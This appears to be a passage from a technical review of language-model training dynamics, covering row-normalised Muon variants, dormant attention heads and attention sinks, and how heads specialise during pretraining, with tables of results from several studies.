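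The two groups disagree about which matrices need row normalisation. Li and colleagues found that it helped even in square and wide matrices, where the rows of an exact polar factor already have equal norms. Dewulf and colleagues mostly got a lower loss when they normalised only the tall ones. The difference may be due to how precisely each group approximated the polar factor. NorMuon used a five-step method, which had an average error of 16% in Dewulf and colleagues' tests, compared with 3% for the twelve-step method they preferred. A rough approximation leaves the row norms of every matrix somewhat uneven, so normalisation has more to correct.

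Zhang and Lin (2026) ran a larger test in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, training models with 286 million, 1.38 billion and 6.44 billion parameters. NorMuon reached a lower loss than Muon at all three sizes. In the 1.38-billion-parameter model, they also applied normalisation to one group of matrices at a time.

| Matrices normalised | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None (Muon) | 2.3587 |
| Attention only | 2.3572 |
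| MLP output only | 2.3463 |
| MLP input only | 2.3448 |
| All (NorMuon) | 2.3442 |
| Aurora | 2.3435 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the MLP layers, as Dewulf and colleagues' account predicts. Normalising either the input or the output weights works almost as well as normalising both. This would make sense if a neuron's input and output weights weaken together, because keeping one set active would restore the gradient on the other. Zhang and Lin compared losses but did not count dead neurons, so they replicated the benefit of even updates without confirming its cause.

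The benefit has other possible explanations. *MUON+* (2026) argues that uneven updates reduce the largest step size at which Muon remains stable. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (Kim, Ozkara and Park, 2026) analyses a simple linear memory that stores pairs of vectors. When the coordinates of the stored answers differ greatly in scale, normalising rows before taking the polar factor allows nearly perfect recall after one update, while Muon alone fails. This memory has no MLP neurons, so row normalisation can help for reasons unrelated to dead neurons.

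Giving every neuron an equal update can also slow learning. Zhang and Lin construct a problem in which one row of the gradient is much larger than the rest and deserves most of the update. On this problem, NorMuon may need a number of steps proportional to the number of rows, while the guaranteed bound on Muon's steps doesn't depend on the number of rows. Kim and colleagues prove that a simplified Aurora, without its running average of row sizes, can diverge on some smooth convex problems. These are worst cases, and the language models in both groups' comparisons did not behave this way.

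### Comparing models trained with different optimisers

Nobody has yet applied the leverage test to matching models trained with Muon and AdamW. Dewulf and colleagues compared Muon only with its row-normalised variants, and both released models they examined were trained with Muon. Li and colleagues saw more uniform updates under AdamW, which suggests that fewer neurons would starve, but that result comes from one matrix at one checkpoint. Neurons can still die under AdamW, as they did in the OPT models.

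A difference in dead neurons between an older, briefly trained model and a recent, heavily trained one may therefore be due to the optimiser rather than the number of training tokens. This is possible even if both models used Muon, because versions of Muon differ in how precisely they compute the polar factor and in whether they normalise rows. Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids the problem. Comparisons between runs would be easier if developers released the momentum matrices along with the weights, because researchers could then compute leverage scores at each checkpoint without reconstructing the momentum from new gradients.

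## How attention heads become dormant

An attention head can't directly output zero or close to it, as an MLP neuron can, because its softmax weights must add up to one. Instead, an idle head usually puts most of its attention on a token called an attention sink. The sink's value vector (x_j W_V W_O in the formula for a head's output) is close to zero, so the head copies very little from it. Removing a dormant head's output barely changes the model's output. Many heads are dormant on one text and active on another, and some become active again later in training.

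### Silence under softmax

Suppose a head is processing the third token of a text. The value vectors are (0.1, 0) for the first token, (3, 4) for the second and (4, −3) for the third. The table shows the head's output for different attention scores. In the last row, the first token has a larger value vector, (5, 0).

| Case | Scores | Weights | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (2.37, 0.33) | 2.39 |
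| Attention on the second token | 0, 5, 0 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | (2.99, 3.93) | 4.93 |
| Sink with a small value vector | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0.15, 0.01) | 0.15 |
| Sink with a large value vector | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (4.98, 0.01) | 4.98 |

A head becomes dormant when it attends mostly to a sink with a small value vector. Spreading attention evenly does not make it dormant, because the head then outputs the average of all three value vectors. The last two rows have identical attention weights, but the output vector in the last row is 34 times as long, so you can't tell from attention weights alone whether a head is dormant.

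An attention sink lets a head be inactive at one position and active at the next. The head would also be inactive if all its value vectors were tiny, but then it would have nothing to copy at positions where its output was needed.

The first token works well as an attention sink because every later position can attend to it. It can't attend to any other token, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. Other tokens can also be sinks. In *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B used the second token, while Llama 2 7B and OLMo-2 7B divided the attention between two sinks.

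Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) report in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that sinks are common even in small models. They compare a sink to a bias in the attention scores, which absorbs surplus attention without contributing to the output. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which doesn't force the attention weights to add up to one, no sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that softmax's fixed total is at least part of the cause.

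Unlike a dead ReLU neuron, a dormant head still gets some gradient, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. But the gradient can be weak. In the example, slightly raising the second token's score would change the output nearly 40 times less in the third row than in the first. A dormant head can therefore become useful again, though it may do so slowly.

### The active-dormant mechanism

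*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) explains attention sinks with a task small enough to analyse. A one-layer transformer with a single head predicts the next character in sequences drawn from an alphabet of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But when the current character is a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

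The MLP layer learned the ordinary predictions and the attention head learned the copying. Removing the head's output made copying worse than random guessing but did not worsen the ordinary predictions. The head was active on the three trigger characters, where it attended to the preceding character. It was dormant on all other characters because it attended to a start marker with a very small value vector.

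Guo and colleagues attribute the sink to two changes that reinforce each other. On an ordinary character, copying anything from the text makes the prediction worse, so training moves attention towards the token that does the least harm, the start marker. As the marker receives more attention, its value vector affects these predictions more, and training removes the parts of the vector that make them worse. Attending to the marker then does even less harm, so training moves more attention to it.

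They prove each half of this loop while holding the other half fixed. Let α be the attention score for the start marker, with the scores for the M other tokens at zero. The weight left for those tokens is

M / (e^α + M), or about M e^(−α) when α is large

If the marker's value vector is already harmless, the score grows with training time t as

α(t) = ½ log t + a bounded term

The growth slows because the leftover weight causes a small error in the prediction, and the loss from a small error is proportional to its square. The gradient on α therefore shrinks as e^(−2α), and the leftover weight falls as 1/√t. In this theory a sink never stops strengthening, but halving the leftover weight takes four times as much training.

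For the other half, α is fixed at a high value. A value vector with random starting entries then shrinks to about 1/√V of its original length, where V is the size of the alphabet (about an eighth for 64 characters). The remaining vector adds the same amount to the score of every possible next character, so it doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

The proof assumes that the MLP layer already makes perfect ordinary predictions and that the head has learned where to attend. It also allows stable states in which α is small and there is no sink, so it doesn't show that a sink must form. In the actual one-layer transformer, α grew roughly as predicted between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then grew faster, and levelled off around step 100,000. Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect by step 1,000, so the sink kept strengthening long after the loss had almost stopped falling. Luo and colleagues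 similarly found that activation ratios in MLP layers converge more slowly than the loss.

With ReLU in place of softmax, the model learned the task within 200 steps and no sink formed, which suggests that softmax contributes to the sinks. In a deeper version of the model, the sinks remained when plain gradient descent replaced the Adam optimiser, so they don't seem to depend on how the optimiser scales its updates, unlike the starved neurons in models trained with Muon.

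### One head in Llama 2, one layer in OLMo

The same mechanism appears in large models. Guo and colleagues examined a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B on text from Wikipedia and code from GitHub. On Wikipedia text, the head attended mostly to the sink, and setting its output to zero hardly changed the loss. On code, it attended to other tokens, and zeroing its output raised the loss considerably. The head would have seemed useless if tested only on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads also depend on context, but they chose this one because the conditions that activate it are easy to describe.

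In layer 24 of OLMo-7B-0424, a large open model with published checkpoints, attention sinks formed early in training. Each checkpoint was tested on the same prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", in which both the first token and the full stop act as sinks. The share of attention on these tokens, averaged over the layer's heads, rose rapidly at the start of training and then stayed between 90% and 100%.

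Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of the sink tokens kept shrinking and the first token's lead in attention scores kept growing. The length of its residual-stream vector increased steadily throughout training. Such changes are hard to see in attention weights that are already close to 100%. If a sink has 95% of the weight, raising its score by 2 relative to all the others increases its weight only to 99.3%, even though the weight left for other tokens falls by a factor of seven.

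These curves are consistent with mutual reinforcement, but they come from one short prompt and one layer. Guo and colleagues also call the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive. Because they averaged over heads, the curves show how strong the sinks were in that layer, but not how many heads were dormant.

### Tests for a dormant head

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared two ways of identifying dormant heads. The First Token test, based on the definition of a sink by Gu and colleagues, counts a head as dormant if its average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. Their own test, HONOR (head output average norm), measures the size of the output instead:

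(average length of the head's output) / (average of that length over all heads in the layer) < τ

With τ = 0.1, a head is dormant on a text if the norm of its output is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the largest share of heads they could remove without lowering average accuracy, and the largest share they could remove while keeping it within 1% of the original.

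| Model | First Token, no loss | HONOR, no loss | First Token, within 1% | HONOR, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 20.3% | 7.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 12.2% | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.0% | 4.2% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 14.9% |

If a loss of up to 1% in accuracy is allowed, HONOR's advantage is small for the two Llama 3 models, which mainly use the first token as a sink. It is large for Qwen2.5-7B, where the sink is the second token, and for Llama 2 7B, which has two sinks. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that require written answers, the First Token test found no heads in OLMo-2 7B that could be removed within this 1% limit, while HONOR found that 16% could be.

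HONOR selects different heads for each question, so these percentages don't mean that developers could permanently delete a sixth of the heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 46 of 1,024 heads (4.5%) were dormant on 95% of the questions in the MMLU benchmark, and none were dormant on all of them.

The published version of the study, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2026), extended the comparison to 12 score functions. Each uses one of six quantities, either as it is or relative to the other heads in the layer: attention to the first token, how concentrated the attention is, the length of the first token's value vector, the average length of all value vectors, the output at the last token, or the average output. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, first-token attention allowed 10% of heads to be removed on average over 14 models, while the best alternative allowed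 21%. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to, the figures were 7% and 14%.

This comparison favours the alternatives, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the best of them separately for each model, using the same benchmark. First-token attention still did better for three models on PIQA and two on WinoGrande. Another weakness of first-token attention is that fewer heads pass the threshold as a text gets longer, because attention spreads over more tokens. Measurements of relative output size vary a lot on short texts but stabilise on longer ones.

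HONOR can be misleading for tracking changes during training because it compares each head with the rest of its layer. If the outputs of all the heads in a layer shrank by the same proportion, HONOR would show no change. If one head's output grew a lot, the others could start to count as dormant even though they hadn't changed.

The number of heads that any of these tests finds dormant depends on the kind of text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran 10,000 extracts from educational web pages, each cut to 500 tokens, through Llama 3.1 8B. Prose and conversation left the most heads dormant, while code, mathematics, citations and lists left the fewest. The share of alphabetic characters alone explained 29.5% of the variation between extracts, and the model's perplexity on the text explained 4.3%. The pattern agrees with what Guo and colleagues saw in their Llama 2 head. It contradicts Sandoval-Segura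 and colleagues' explanation that models use more heads for fluent English because they have had more training on it.

### The share of dormant heads over training

The first version of the study also tracked the share of dormant heads during the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B, using HONOR on MMLU questions at 109 checkpoints from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens. Less than 0.1% of heads were dormant before 5 billion tokens, or 0.7 tokens per parameter. The share then rose to a peak at about 55 billion tokens (7.5 per parameter) and generally declined afterwards, reaching 16.5% at the end of the run (about 550 per parameter).

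The peak came well before the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A measurement near the peak would have overestimated the final share of dormant heads, while one at 5 billion tokens would have shown almost none. The learning rate doesn't easily explain the later changes, because it reached its maximum in the first 2,000 steps and then fell smoothly, including around 2 trillion tokens, when the share of dormant heads dropped slightly.

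Individual heads can change even when the total number of dormant heads stays fairly stable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show some heads that stayed dormant or active throughout training and others that switched in either direction. One head in layer 15 became dormant early in training and was active again by about 2 trillion tokens.

They argue that such a return is unlikely if sinks and small value vectors reinforce each other. However, the theory only applies while the model predicts equally well without the head. If other parts of the network change so that the head could improve predictions, reactivating it would lower the loss, and the weak gradient through the sink allows training to do so. The head could also have crossed HONOR's threshold because the other heads in layer 15 changed. Measuring the loss with and without the head at several checkpoints would distinguish the two explanations.

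### The share of heads with a sink

By contrast, Xu compared three models in the 1-billion-parameter class and found far more sink heads and almost no reversals. Xu measured attention instead of output. On synthetic sequences of 256 tokens, a head counted as a sink head if it gave the first token at least 30 times as much attention as the average for other tokens. The table shows the share of heads that passed this test. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token.

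| Model | Early in training | Middle of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10.9% at 6 billion tokens | 46.1% at 80 billion | 57.8% at 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 7.4% at 117 billion | 70.3% at 264 billion | 80.9% at 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 3.5% at 20 billion | 42.2% at 104 billion | 75.8% at 5,117 billion |

These shares are much higher than the 16.5% of heads that are dormant in OLMo-2 7B, partly because Xu's test is easy to pass. A head that spreads the rest of its attention evenly over about 255 other tokens passes with only around 10% on the first token. Such a head could still copy a great deal from the other tokens, so many of Xu's sink heads may be useful.

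Sinks appeared at very different times in the three models. In Pythia 1B, more than 10% of heads were sinks by 6 billion tokens. OLMo 1B had none at 52 billion tokens, or about 50 tokens per parameter, but their share then jumped by 63 percentage points between two consecutive measurements. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, it took 10 to 20 times as many tokens for half of all heads to become sinks as for the first heads that continue repeated sequences to appear. Useful heads and sinks therefore form in separate events in these models.

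Xu attributes the difference between the sudden rise in OLMo 1B and the gradual one in OLMoE to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. But each model comes from a single run, and OLMoE also trained on about twice as many tokens per step. The rise in OLMo 1B also fell between two measurements 147 billion tokens apart, so it could have happened at any point in that interval or been spread across all of it.

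Xu reports that in all three models, once a head became a sink head, it remained one to the end of training. This doesn't fit Xu's own counts for OLMo 1B, which put the first sink head at 10 billion tokens but show none at 23 or 52 billion. Even if no sink head ever reverted, this would not rule out the switching that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw, because a head can keep well over 10% of its attention on the first token while the rest of its attention, or the value vectors it copies, changes enough to make its output large again.

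In every model, the first two layers had no sink heads at any checkpoint. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and then spread outwards, reaching the third layer of OLMoE only after about 2.5 trillion tokens. The first layers may lack sinks because a sink can form only after early layers have given the first token a distinctive vector. Guo and colleagues found some support for this in a three-layer model trained on their copying task. When they removed the first layer's output, the sink in the middle layer disappeared and the start marker's value vector returned to a normal length.

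Gu and colleagues varied the optimiser settings, data, loss function and architecture, and found that attention sinks emerge after effective optimisation on enough training data. How much data is enough differs between models. The position of the sink also depended on the data and the loss function, so a test that checks only the first token may work for one training setup and miss the sinks in another.

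### Weaker sinks with an output gate

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026), the researchers gave heads another way to be silent. They trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, or about 37 tokens per parameter. One of them had a gate that multiplies each coordinate of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

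gated output = head output × sigmoid(x W_g)

Here x is the vector at the current position and W_g is a learned matrix. In the three-token example, a gate value of 0.03 would shrink the output with evenly spread attention from 2.39 to 0.07, so the head could output almost nothing without a sink. The gated model had slightly narrower MLP layers to keep the number of parameters similar.

In the model without a gate, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers during training. The gate largely prevented this rise. By the end, the first token received an average of 8.4% of attention in the ungated model and 1.3% in the gated one. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same kind of gate reduced first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

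Kim and colleagues also measured the gradient on the first token's value vector. In the ungated model, it was 25 times the average for other tokens, because every later position that attends to a sink sends gradient back to it. With the gate, it was only 6 times the average. In the theory of Guo and colleagues, the sink's value vector needs a large gradient to change quickly, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the gradient causes the vector to shrink.

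Weaker sinks don't necessarily mean fewer dormant heads. Kim and colleagues measured first-token attention but did not count idle heads, and a gated head can be idle wherever its attention goes. In a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters, the gates left less than 5% of the energy (squared length) in the main components of the attention output, whether or not these components were associated with sinks. A test based on attention weights would miss heads that the gates had silenced. To compare how many heads are dormant in gated and ungated models, researchers would have to measure each head's output, after the gate if there is one, and check how much the loss rises when they remove that output.

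## How attention heads take on distinct roles

An attention head specialises when it starts doing an identifiable job that most other heads don't do, such as attending to the previous token or helping to close brackets. Heads behave much alike at the start of training and separate at different times, sometimes within a thousand steps. Several well-known roles appear within the first few billion tokens. That is long before a model with 1 billion parameters reaches its compute-optimal number of training tokens, but a much smaller model can already be past its own.

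### Pattern scores and removal tests

The most direct measure of a head's specialisation is where it attends. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) scores previous-token heads by their average attention to the token just before the current one, so a score of 0.9 means that 90% of the head's attention goes to that token on average.

To find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, Xu instead uses the attention ratio from the test for sink heads, with a different target position. Each test sequence consists of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A then occurs again. The target is B, and the ratio must be at least 50, which a head reaches by putting about 16% of its attention on B if it spreads the rest evenly. Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass by having memorised common phrases.

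A pattern score doesn't show whether the model uses what the head copies. To test this, researchers replace the head's output with zero, its average output, or its output on a different text, and measure how much the loss rises. Using the average keeps any constant part of the output that later layers rely on, while using zero removes it.

Pattern scores and removal tests can give different results. In OLMoE, Xu found a head that attends to earlier occurrences of the current token and never had an induction ratio above 1. Removing it lowered accuracy on the repeated-pair task by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer, although accuracy was only about 4% to 5% before removal. An induction score would miss this head even though it contributes to the task. A large removal effect can also be hard to interpret. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from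 Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads with the largest effects, especially in early Pythia checkpoints, behaved like attention sinks.

The share of heads found to be specialised depends on how many heads a study examines. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), assigned a known role to 27 of 144 heads in Pythia 160M (19%) and 65 of 384 in Pythia 410M (17%), and concluded that the share stays constant with model size. But it classified only the 30 highest-ranked heads in the smaller model and the 80 highest-ranked in the larger, about 21% of the heads in each. Neither share could have exceeded 21%, so their similarity is weak evidence that the share stays constant.

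Researchers can also compare heads with each other, since heads should become less alike as they specialise. This doesn't require a list of known roles, but it can't show what any head does.

### The refined local learning coefficient

The refined local learning coefficient measures how complex a head is, in the sense of how precisely its weights have to be set to keep the loss at its current level. If many changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, the coefficient is low. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour.

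To define it, keep all the other weights fixed and let v* be the head's trained weights. Let vol(t) be the volume of weight settings near v* with a loss less than t above the loss at v*. Then

λ = − limit as t → 0 of log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ]

Suppose the head had a single weight v and the loss rose as (v − v*)². The settings whose loss is within t of the minimum form an interval of length 2√t, which is proportional to t^½, so λ is ½. With a second weight that matters equally, the settings form a disc of area πt, which is proportional to t, so λ is 1. If the second weight had no effect on the loss, λ would stay at ½. If the loss for a single weight rose as (v − v*)⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, λ would be ¼.

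The loss can be computed on any text. A head that mainly helps predict code should have a higher coefficient on code than on ordinary prose, because changing its weights raises the loss more on code.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a real attention head, which has thousands of weights. Wang and colleagues estimate λ by making small random changes to the head's weights:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss with changed weights − original loss)

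The sampling method favours small changes that keep the loss low. The factor nβ was 30 in the experiments, so an estimate of 3 means the changes raised the loss by 0.1 on average.

The theory assumes the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true coefficients of transformers are also unknown, so researchers cannot check the estimates against them. Wang and colleagues think the estimates probably rank heads correctly even if the values are inaccurate.

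### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears once and "Ada" appears again later, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers. Treating each name as one token, they work as follows:

1. At the position of "Lovelace", a previous-token head attends to "Ada" and copies information about it into the residual stream. The vector at that position now contains both the current token and the one before it.
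2. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, gives a high attention score to any position that had "Ada" before it. It therefore attends to "Lovelace" and copies it to the output.

The second step works because the induction head's key matrix takes the previous-token head's output as input. Together, the two heads can continue names and phrases that never occurred in the training data.

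Induction heads appear suddenly. According to Xu's summary, Olsson and colleagues (2022) linked their formation to a bump in the loss curve early in training. At the same point, models quickly got better at in-context learning, or using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

The table shows Xu's measurements for the strongest induction head in the fully trained Pythia 1B. The last column gives an estimate of how many independent directions the head's output varies along.

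| Training tokens | Induction ratio | Directions in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.54 billion | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 1.07 billion | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 6.3 billion | 171.8 | 48.1 |
| 21 billion | 150.7 | 35.6 |
| 80 billion | 147.9 | 26.4 |
| 300 billion | 181.6 | 28.3 |

One head's output became much more varied before the head showed any induction pattern. Xu found the same order in every final induction head sampled from the three models in that study. The output of other kinds of heads also becomes more varied, so we can't use this early sign to predict which heads will do induction.

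The table skips from 1.07 to 6.3 billion tokens, but Xu also measured Pythia 1B at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, when its strongest induction head already had a ratio of 125. The first strong induction head therefore probably appeared between 1 and 2 tokens per parameter. OLMo 1B had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and OLMoE had at least five at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. All three models could therefore do induction by roughly the compute-optimal number of tokens, though not necessarily with the same heads that did it at the end of training.

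### Sixteen heads in a two-layer model

The most detailed record of how a whole set of heads develops comes from a very small model. Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. It was trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 sequences. If each sequence filled the 1,024-token context, training used about 5 billion tokens, or 1,700 per parameter.

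Earlier work on the same training run had divided it into five stages:

| Stage | Main development |
|---|---|
| LM1 | The model learns which tokens often follow each other |
| LM2 | It learns longer common sequences, some with gaps |
| LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500) | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | Induction heads develop |
| LM5 | The model converges |

Wang and colleagues call common sequences multigrams, including those with gaps, such as "prevent … from". By the end of training, 11 of the 16 heads mainly helped to predict multigrams. The other five were two previous-token heads and one head that attended to the current token in the first layer, and two induction heads in the second.

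The heads' complexity curves started similar and then diverged by type. Clustering the heads by these curves alone gave the same types that Wang and colleagues found by analysing the heads' behaviour. The agreement is impressive, but they chose the number of clusters by eye. Among the second-layer multigram heads, those with higher complexity tended to have memorised more multigrams.

The heads separated in roughly this order:

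- One first-layer multigram head diverged from the others during the first three stages. It attended to spaces at the time, but by the end it was an ordinary multigram head.
- The effect of removing the current-token head began to rise towards the end of LM2 and peaked in LM4.
- The effect of removing the previous-token heads rose during LM4, while the induction heads that depend on them were forming.
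- One induction head developed during LM4 and the other several thousand steps later.

By the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same complexity on general text, but the later one had much higher complexity on code. Removing the later head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters. Two heads with the same general role can therefore specialise further in different kinds of text.

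Some multigram heads changed roles during training. At first, heads in both layers memorised simple sequences independently. Around the end of LM3, the first-layer heads began to lose some of these sequences and to pass information to the second-layer heads, which shifted to more complex ones. Wang and colleagues call this the multigram circuit. For example, at step 8,500 one first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head had taken over this role. Another first-layer head went from completing words such as "transformation" to helping with brackets.

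They tested the circuit on a second-layer head that helps close brackets. At each checkpoint, they replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to the bracket head. For nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time they expected the first-layer heads to change roles. For brackets that weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training. The change was also visible in the weights, as the second-layer multigram heads came to read more from the first-layer heads' outputs during LM4.

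Three more runs with different random seeds were broadly similar to the first. Two of the four runs had only one induction head and one previous-token head, and some had no LM3 stage. The clusters from the first run still classified most heads correctly in the other three.

The timing differs greatly from Pythia 1B in tokens per parameter. The small model had trained on about 290 tokens per parameter when LM4 began at step 8,500, while Pythia 1B had trained on only 1 to 2 when its first strong induction head appeared. Their total tokens were much closer, at roughly 0.9 billion for the small model and 1 to 2 billion for Pythia 1B. The comparison is rough because the models differ in batch size, vocabulary and data, but it suggests that total tokens may be the better guide to when induction heads form.

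A model without MLP layers may also need its heads for work that neurons would otherwise do, such as memorising common sequences. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses a related method to track how heads develop, also studies a model with 3 million parameters. The evidence from larger models comes mainly from attention patterns and removal tests, as in Xu's work. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) combines the two in Pythia 14M and 410M. It looks for heads whose attention to a disambiguating word rises as the model gets better at distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words. It then removes those heads and, in the 14M model, also tests the removal of other heads from the same layer for comparison.

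### Why heads separate late and suddenly

Two simplified models help explain why heads first learn the same thing and then take on different roles. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a single attention layer that has to pick out one token carrying a signal from several that contain only noise. Each head has one learned vector, which it compares with every token. In the simplest case, the signal has one part that is always the same and another that changes sign at random from one sequence to the next.

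All the heads first learn the constant part, because the gradient pushes them in the same direction. To use the part that changes sign, some heads have to respond to the positive version and others to the negative one. Heads with identical weights would get identical gradients and never take on different roles, so these roles have to develop from small random differences between the heads.

With vectors of D dimensions, each head's initial alignment with the changing part is about 1/√D. This alignment grows roughly exponentially, so the time before heads visibly split is proportional to log D. In simulations with D = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant part after about 1 unit of time and the changing part after about 10. Because of the logarithm, squaring D would only double the time before heads begin to learn the changing part. If the signal has several parts of different strengths,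 heads learn them one after another, starting with the strongest.

This fits the small model of Wang and colleagues, where the complexity curves began together and separated in stages. It also gives a reason for the timing to differ between runs, since the split depends on the random starting weights. However, the theory leaves out a lot, including MLP layers and learned value matrices. Its layer averages the outputs of all heads with equal weight, and softmax can't switch a head off, so heads that stay redundant add noise to the output.

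Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, study how the training data affects the timing. In their task, the correct answer depends on only one of T tokens, each a vector of d numbers. The model has to learn which token matters and also a weight matrix that turns this token into the answer. Let w measure how well the matrix matches the correct one, and let Δa be the relevant token's lead in attention score. Both start at zero, and near the start of training they follow

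rate of change of w = (1 + Δa) / (√d × T)

rate of change of Δa = w / (√d × T)

At first, Δa can't grow because w is zero, and attending to the right token doesn't help until the matrix can use that token. The matrix learns slowly because the right token gets only 1/T of the attention. After a time of 0.1 × √d × T, w has reached 0.1 but Δa only 0.005. From then on each speeds up the other, so the loss barely changes for a long time and then drops sharply. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to √d × T, apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the plateau.

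Repetition shortens the plateau in two ways. If the relevant token appears B times in each sequence, the plateau is about B times shorter, since the token gets more attention from the start. If one particular token is the relevant one in an extra share p of the training sequences, the plateau shrinks by a factor of about

√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.5, it is about four times shorter. The model learns the frequent token first, which shifts attention to the right position and helps the model learn the other tokens.

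An ordinary two-layer transformer with four heads per layer showed the same sudden change, but the length of the plateau grew as T to the power 0.80 and d to the power 1.29. The theory therefore predicts which changes delay the transition better than it predicts the length of the delay. Zucchet and colleagues also tested a recall task that transformers typically solve with an induction head. The model receives pairs of tokens, then the first token of one pair, and must output the second. Learning time grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made learning take nearly five times as long.

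In this task, repeating the queried token within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and using some tokens more often across sequences made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition taught the model shortcuts that failed on data without repetition, such as giving the most frequent answer. Two models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter can therefore be at different stages of specialisation if one's training data is more repetitive.

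Both attention layers in the recall task learned their patterns at the same time, but in Wang and colleagues' model, previous-token heads developed one stage before induction heads. This may be because attending to the previous token already helps predict natural text, whereas in the recall task it is useless without the second step.

### Middle layers first

Heads in different layers also seem to start from common features. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights of attention-only transformers in the first steps of training on real text. The formulas are the same for every layer and depend only on simple statistics, such as which words follow each other and which tend to appear in the same context.

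Im and colleagues examined individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 of Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers. For each head, they compared the associations between tokens in its weights with those predicted by the formulas. If all the heads in a layer match the formulas equally well, they probably still share the same early features. A growing spread in how well they match suggests that they are specialising. The spread grew fastest in layer 13, while layer 2 was slow to learn even the common features. The researchers suggest that specialisation begins in the middle layers.

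The exact starting point is uncertain because only three layers were tested. The method feeds the model one token at a time, so it can't detect roles that depend on a token's position, such as attending to the previous token. A head can also move away from the early features without taking on a useful role.

### One head in Pythia 160M

Head 9 of layer 8 in Pythia 160M took on its role late in training, and quickly. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied it in *Copying Before Suppression* using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In the fully trained model, the head helps by attending to the second "John" and lowering that name's score.

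The table shows how this head changes through training. The head's direct effect is how much its output changes the repeated name's score, and a negative number means the head makes that name less likely.

| Step | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the score for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 26 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 39 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
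| 143,000 | 300 billion | 1,850 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

At step 2,000, the model had already trained on more than the compute-optimal budget of about 3.2 billion tokens, but the head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention. In a 160M model trained on only that budget, the head would therefore probably not have this role. However, a run planned for that budget would lower its learning rate sooner, which could change the result.

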